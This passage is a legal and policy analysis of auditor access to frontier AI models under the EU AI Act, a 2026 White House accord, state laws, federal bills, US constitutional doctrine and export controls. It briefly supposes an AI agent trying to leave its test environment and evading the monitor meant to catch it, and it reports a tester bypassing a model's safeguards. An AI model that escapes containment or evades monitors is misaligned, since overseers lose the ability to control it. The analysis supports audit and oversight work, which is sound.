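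In an open letter, Pour Demain, two other organizations and several researchers urged EU leaders to let the Commission use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding rules currently depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those claims.

Security is another reason for the Commission to leave weights where they are. If it held copies of several developers' weights, it would be an extremely valuable target, and the theft of vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency in 2020 shows that attackers target EU bodies. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect the information they obtain and delete it when they no longer need it, and the Regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. But neither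 sets a standard comparable to RAND's security levels.

### If an American developer refuses

If a developer in San Francisco ignored an access decision, the Commission could not send officers to the developer's offices to enforce it, and would have to rely on fines and its control over the EU market.

Fining a developer would take time, because the Commission would have to prepare its findings, let the developer's lawyers see the evidence and hear the developer's reply. The developer could then go to court. EU countries can enforce a final fine against any assets the developer has there, which is a serious threat to one with many European customers but much less so to one that sells little in the EU and keeps its money elsewhere. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them and does not clearly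 authorise the Commission to impose them.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer's refusal to give access to weights would help show that it broke the Act, but not that there is a risk of serious damage.

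The texts allow models to be restricted from the European market, although Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot do this and that fines are its strongest power. His claim is more plausible in practice, because people in Europe might still reach a banned model over the internet. For a closed model, the Commission would depend on the developer to block European users or on European businesses to stop buying the service.

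A developer might also gain by refusing an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a developer that blocks the evaluation may leave the Commission without the evidence for such a request. The Commission could still fine the developer or ask it to withdraw the model, but withdrawal is a drastic response that would hurt European customers, and the developer would challenge it as disproportionate. The AI Act has no equivalent of the American ban on selling drugs from a factory whose owner obstructs an inspection.

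The Commission would have its strongest case if it asked only for hosted access and offered the developer reasonable security conditions. The developer could not credibly claim that complying would mean sending its weights to Brussels, and would find it harder to use US export controls as an excuse. If the developer still refused, a court would be more likely to see a fine as proportionate.

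## United States proposals and the constitutional limits on them

Congress has not given any regulator a power like the European Commission's. American auditors rely on contracts with developers and on a voluntary accord with the White House. Frontier AI laws in California and New York require disclosure but do not give auditors a right of access. Three federal bills would go further. A carefully designed access law would probably survive a constitutional challenge, though export controls could still keep foreign auditors away from the weights.

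### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

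The clause on auditors, which appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. It does not mention access to weights, models or records.

An auditor could comply with the clause without querying the model. Suppose a company has a monitor that should raise an alarm when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. The auditor could read the alarm logs, interview the staff and report that the monitor works. But the auditor might need white-box access to find out whether the model can recognise and evade the monitor.

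*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are any standards to check against. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, so one could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December.

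Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and the accord allows that its measures may later become law.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably help established firms like hers. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor also calls for rules, partly so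 that careless competitors cannot undercut careful ones.

The criticism is sound despite these interests, because the audit clause contains no such definitions. Groups outside the audit business also want rules. Two weeks before the accord, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026).

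### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how developers use outside assessors, and their reports on new models must describe how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require audits, because legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required one every year from 2030. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which also included yearly audits.

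New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act does not give the new office the right to inspect companies that the department's bank examiners have.

SB 53 could still help an auditor whom a developer has already promised access. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's framework promised an outside evaluator hosted weight access before each release and Anthropic then refused it, California's attorney general could sue. Anthropic could avoid this by changing the framework first, though it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

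### Access under the three federal bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who would do the testing and how the government could respond to a developer that refuses.

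Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support, so some of the July details may have changed.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it. A developer that learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power might therefore fall outside the Act.

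Under the bill, a developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed its own published framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, although the developer could pay for the audit. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also be assessed by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises this combination because the bill does not set technical standards that would soon be out of date. The verifier's judgment matters more than the compliance audit because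 a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

Verifiers would have a strong reason to demand good access, because a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July text also treats unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" even if it harms nobody. A developer would therefore have to report weights that leaked through an auditor. SB 53 counts unauthorised access only if it leads to death or injury.

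The sponsors were less clear about what verifiers could see. According to a summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, their June draft required developers to give verifiers "sufficient access to company materials". A verifier could argue that this includes weights, while a developer could argue that "materials" means documents. The EU's Implementing Regulation avoids this ambiguity by naming weights.

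News reports also differ on the June draft's fines. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives $1 million per violation, and ArcaMax gives up to $1 million per day. A company that barely qualified as very large would earn an average of about $1.7 billion a year. A single $1 million fine would be 0.06% of that, and a year of $1 million daily fines would total $365 million, or about 22%. The draft also provided for injunctions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). An injunction might work better than a fine, because a judge can keep raising the penalty for disobeying it.

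The July bill would have let the Commerce Department suspend a model, even for use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. But Policy Gradients describes this as a power for imminent catastrophic risks, so refusing an auditor would probably not be enough to trigger it. Developers could redact sensitive material from the public versions of the assessments but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies (PolicyRisk, 2026). A government official could then read the kind of evidence that METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish.

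Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would also rely on independent verification organizations. The approval rule would give the government the same kind of leverage the FDA has, but that leverage would come too late for a model that causes harm during testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills. They note that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

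| | Who gets in | What they examine | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Company controls; the audit clause is silent on access | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody by right | Not applicable | Penalties only for breaking disclosure duties or, under SB 53, the developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | "Company materials" in the June draft | Fines and injunctions in the June draft |
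| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Advanced models before release | It may not get approval to release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Models before internal use or release | The government can block release |

Under all three bills, anyone given access must either work for the government or be recognised by it. An academic without a licence would get no more access under them than under the AI Act.

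### Testing an access law against the ban on unreasonable searches

Suppose Congress passed a simpler law requiring every frontier developer to give a licensed private auditor hosted weight access for eight weeks a year. The auditor could work at the developer's offices or through a secure login, and a developer that refused would pay a daily fine. Suppose a developer then sued, arguing that the law allows unreasonable searches, takes its property and gives government power to a private firm.

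The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. It restrains the government, but courts can treat a private party as the government's agent. The Supreme Court did so in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules. If federal law compels a company to admit an auditor, the auditor would probably count as an agent too.

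In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to search an Idaho electrical and plumbing business. He had no warrant and no complaint to investigate, and the owner turned him away. The Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the agency could get one without suspecting a violation if it showed that it had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

Inspectors can sometimes search businesses in a "closely regulated" industry without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld surprise police inspections of yards that dismantled cars. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and must need warrantless inspections to further that interest. The statute must also limit when, where and what officers can inspect, so that it is an adequate substitute for a warrant.

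The Court narrowed that exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, and owners who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck down the rule because owners could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels.

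Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than any of those four. The government could cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), in which the Court observed that a new industry with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, might qualify without a long history. Congress could avoid the question by giving the developer ten days to object before a judge and starting the fines only after the judge has ruled.

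A ten-day delay would do little harm to an eight-week audit if the evidence survived. Ranbaxy's managers used the time before an announced inspection to produce false documents. The law should therefore make the developer preserve its checkpoints, logs and training records as soon as the auditor asks for access. The *Patel* ruling similarly let police guard a hotel's records while the owner waited for a hearing.

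### When sharing a trade secret becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Closed weights are probably trade secrets, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected to new rules that let the agency use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. Between 1972 and 1978, the law had guaranteed that such data would stay confidential. The Court held that violating this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted later, because by then it knew the new rules and had accepted them in exchange for approval.

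A Massachusetts law went further than the pesticide law. It required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, and it let the state publish the lists if this might reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court blocked the requirement in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), though the judges in the majority disagreed about the reasons. Publication would have destroyed the trade secrets' value, but the companies had not objected to giving the information to authorities that kept it confidential.

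A requirement to give auditors hosted weight access is much easier to defend than the Massachusetts law. The developer keeps its secret and can still sell the model, while the auditor is legally bound to confidentiality. Congress could make the requirement easier to defend by temporarily banning auditors from working for competitors and by allowing them to publish their conclusions but not technical secrets. A law that forced the auditor to publish the model's architecture would be much harder to defend.

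The developer's best reply comes from *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a federal programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The government argued that the growers, like the pesticide maker Monsanto, had accepted this condition in return for permission to sell. The Court disagreed because selling raisins is not a special government benefit, and it distinguished Monsanto's case as one about hazardous products.

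A developer would argue that its chatbot is more like raisins than pesticide. The government's position is stronger for a model that can find software flaws or give advice on pathogens, and weaker for a model with no known dangerous ability. Congress should therefore limit the law to models with serious hazards, and explain those hazards in the statute. It should also expect more resistance over models trained before the law existed, since their developers could not have taken its conditions into account.

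Even if a developer won a takings claim, the audits might continue. The Court refused to block the pesticide law because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation. After an eight-week visit without a leak, a developer's loss might be little more than the cost of staff time and computing. If an auditor let the weights leak, the developer would claim far more, although the government would argue that a leak it had forbidden was not a taking.

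### Private auditors on private property

The developer would rely even more heavily on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, to talk to workers. The Supreme Court held that this took the farmers' right to keep people out, and that even short visits could be a taking. A private auditor's legal right to spend eight weeks in a developer's offices looks rather similar to the organisers' right of access.

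The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections. The government can generally require access as a condition of a licence, permit or registration if the condition is closely connected to a legitimate purpose and roughly proportionate to the risk. An auditor who tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon has a purpose much like a safety inspector's, unlike the union organisers, who were not there to inspect anything.

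But the Court was discussing government inspections, and the developer would stress that the auditor is a private firm. The government could reply that the auditor resembles an inspector if it holds a federal licence, investigates questions that an agency has set and reports to that agency. That reply would be weaker if the auditor chose its own questions and sold the results.

The daily fine in the hypothetical law is also a weakness, because it punishes a developer without making access a condition of any permission. The law would be easier to defend in court if Congress required each developer to register a dangerous model before using or releasing it, and made the audit a condition of registration. Eight weeks of tests on such a model would probably be proportionate, but a right to read every employee's messages would be harder to justify.

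Courts have not settled whether the *Cedar Point* rule covers a remote login. The case was about land, but *Horne* also protects movable property, which includes servers. Still, a remote login lets the developer keep using its machines and doesn't bring a stranger into its offices. Congress could reduce this risk by preferring remote access wherever the security rules allow it.

### Decisions that an agency has to keep

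Congress can use private experts, but it can't let private firms govern other companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission made the decisions. The Court followed the same reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which let a private company help run a telephone subsidy fund under a federal agency's control.

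The law on enforcement by private bodies is less settled. Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private organization, power to investigate and punish people in horse racing. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that its enforcement powers were unconstitutional, but in 2025 the Supreme Court told that court to reconsider.

An auditor that only tests a model and reports the results should be safe from this objection. The hypothetical law would be more vulnerable if a private auditor's refusal to approve a model automatically banned it. The FRONTIER Act's July text comes close to the constitutional limit because it requires each verifier to have a procedure for "prescribing" corrective action. Congress could fix this by letting developers appeal any such instruction to the Commerce Department for a final decision. Auditors should also have no commercial interest in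 a developer's rivals, since in *Carter Coal* the Court particularly objected to companies having power over their competitors.

These changes would make the private auditor much more like an expert appointed by a regulator. The agency would choose the subjects, read the findings first and decide what to do about them. Independent researchers, who choose their own questions, would gain least from the law.

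### How export controls could block foreign auditors

An auditor with a valid right of access may still need an export licence. The Export Administration Regulations govern which goods, software and technology people can send abroad from the United States. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology inside the country to a foreign person who is not a permanent resident counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If the regulations controlled model weights, a French researcher in San Francisco might need a licence to open files that her American colleague could open without one. Deliberate violations can carry up to 20 years in prison.

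The government can use these rules suddenly, as it did on 12 June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

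David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow method that revealed only a few minor software flaws, all of which the government already knew about.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the directive's controls on both models on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued.

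The legal basis for the directive was much stronger for weights than for ordinary use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a "release" of technology. Someone who sends a prompt through an API never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and in 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access alone is not a release. The department could reply that users can train a rival model on a large number of the model's answers. Rozenshtein adds that a dangerous answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology.

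Hosted weight access falls between these cases, and its treatment would depend on what the auditor can see.

| Access for a foreign auditor | Probable treatment if the weights are controlled |
|---|---|
| A copy sent to Brussels | An export |
| Weight files the auditor can open in San Francisco | A deemed export |
| The auditor's code runs beside the weights and returns only limited results | Unsettled, with a good argument that nobody has released the weights |
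| Queries through an API | Probably not an export of the weights |

The interfaces that protect weights from theft could therefore also help foreign auditors comply with export law. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would weaken that argument if enacted, because it would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology.

In May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list. No general control on weights has replaced it, so most auditors from allied countries probably need no licence at present. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a confidential letter, as it did in June. An evaluator's foreign staff could then lose access the same day, halfway through an audit.

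The European Commission's evaluators would face the same risk, because the regulations treat foreign governments and international organizations as foreign persons. If the Commission ordered hosted access to a model and the US government then issued a directive like the June one, the developer would have to shut out the Commission's staff or break US law. The June directive covered queries as well as weights, so even black-box tests would have stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute would have lost access under the same wording. Under a control limited to weights, both bodies could still query the model but could not run the white-box tests that need direct access.

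The developer could cite the directive as a reason not to pay an EU fine, since it had not chosen to refuse access. The Commission could avoid part of the problem by appointing American experts to run the tests in the United States and send back the results. Some results might still need a licence, for example if they explained how to make the model write a working cyberweapon.

An American access law could require the Commerce Department to decide quickly on licences for approved foreign auditors, and could protect audits that had already begun. Congress might instead admit only US citizens as auditors, which would be easier to enforce. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could shut out foreign employees whom developers need to fix the problems that worry the government. A citizenship rule would likewise shut out foreign staff whom auditors need.
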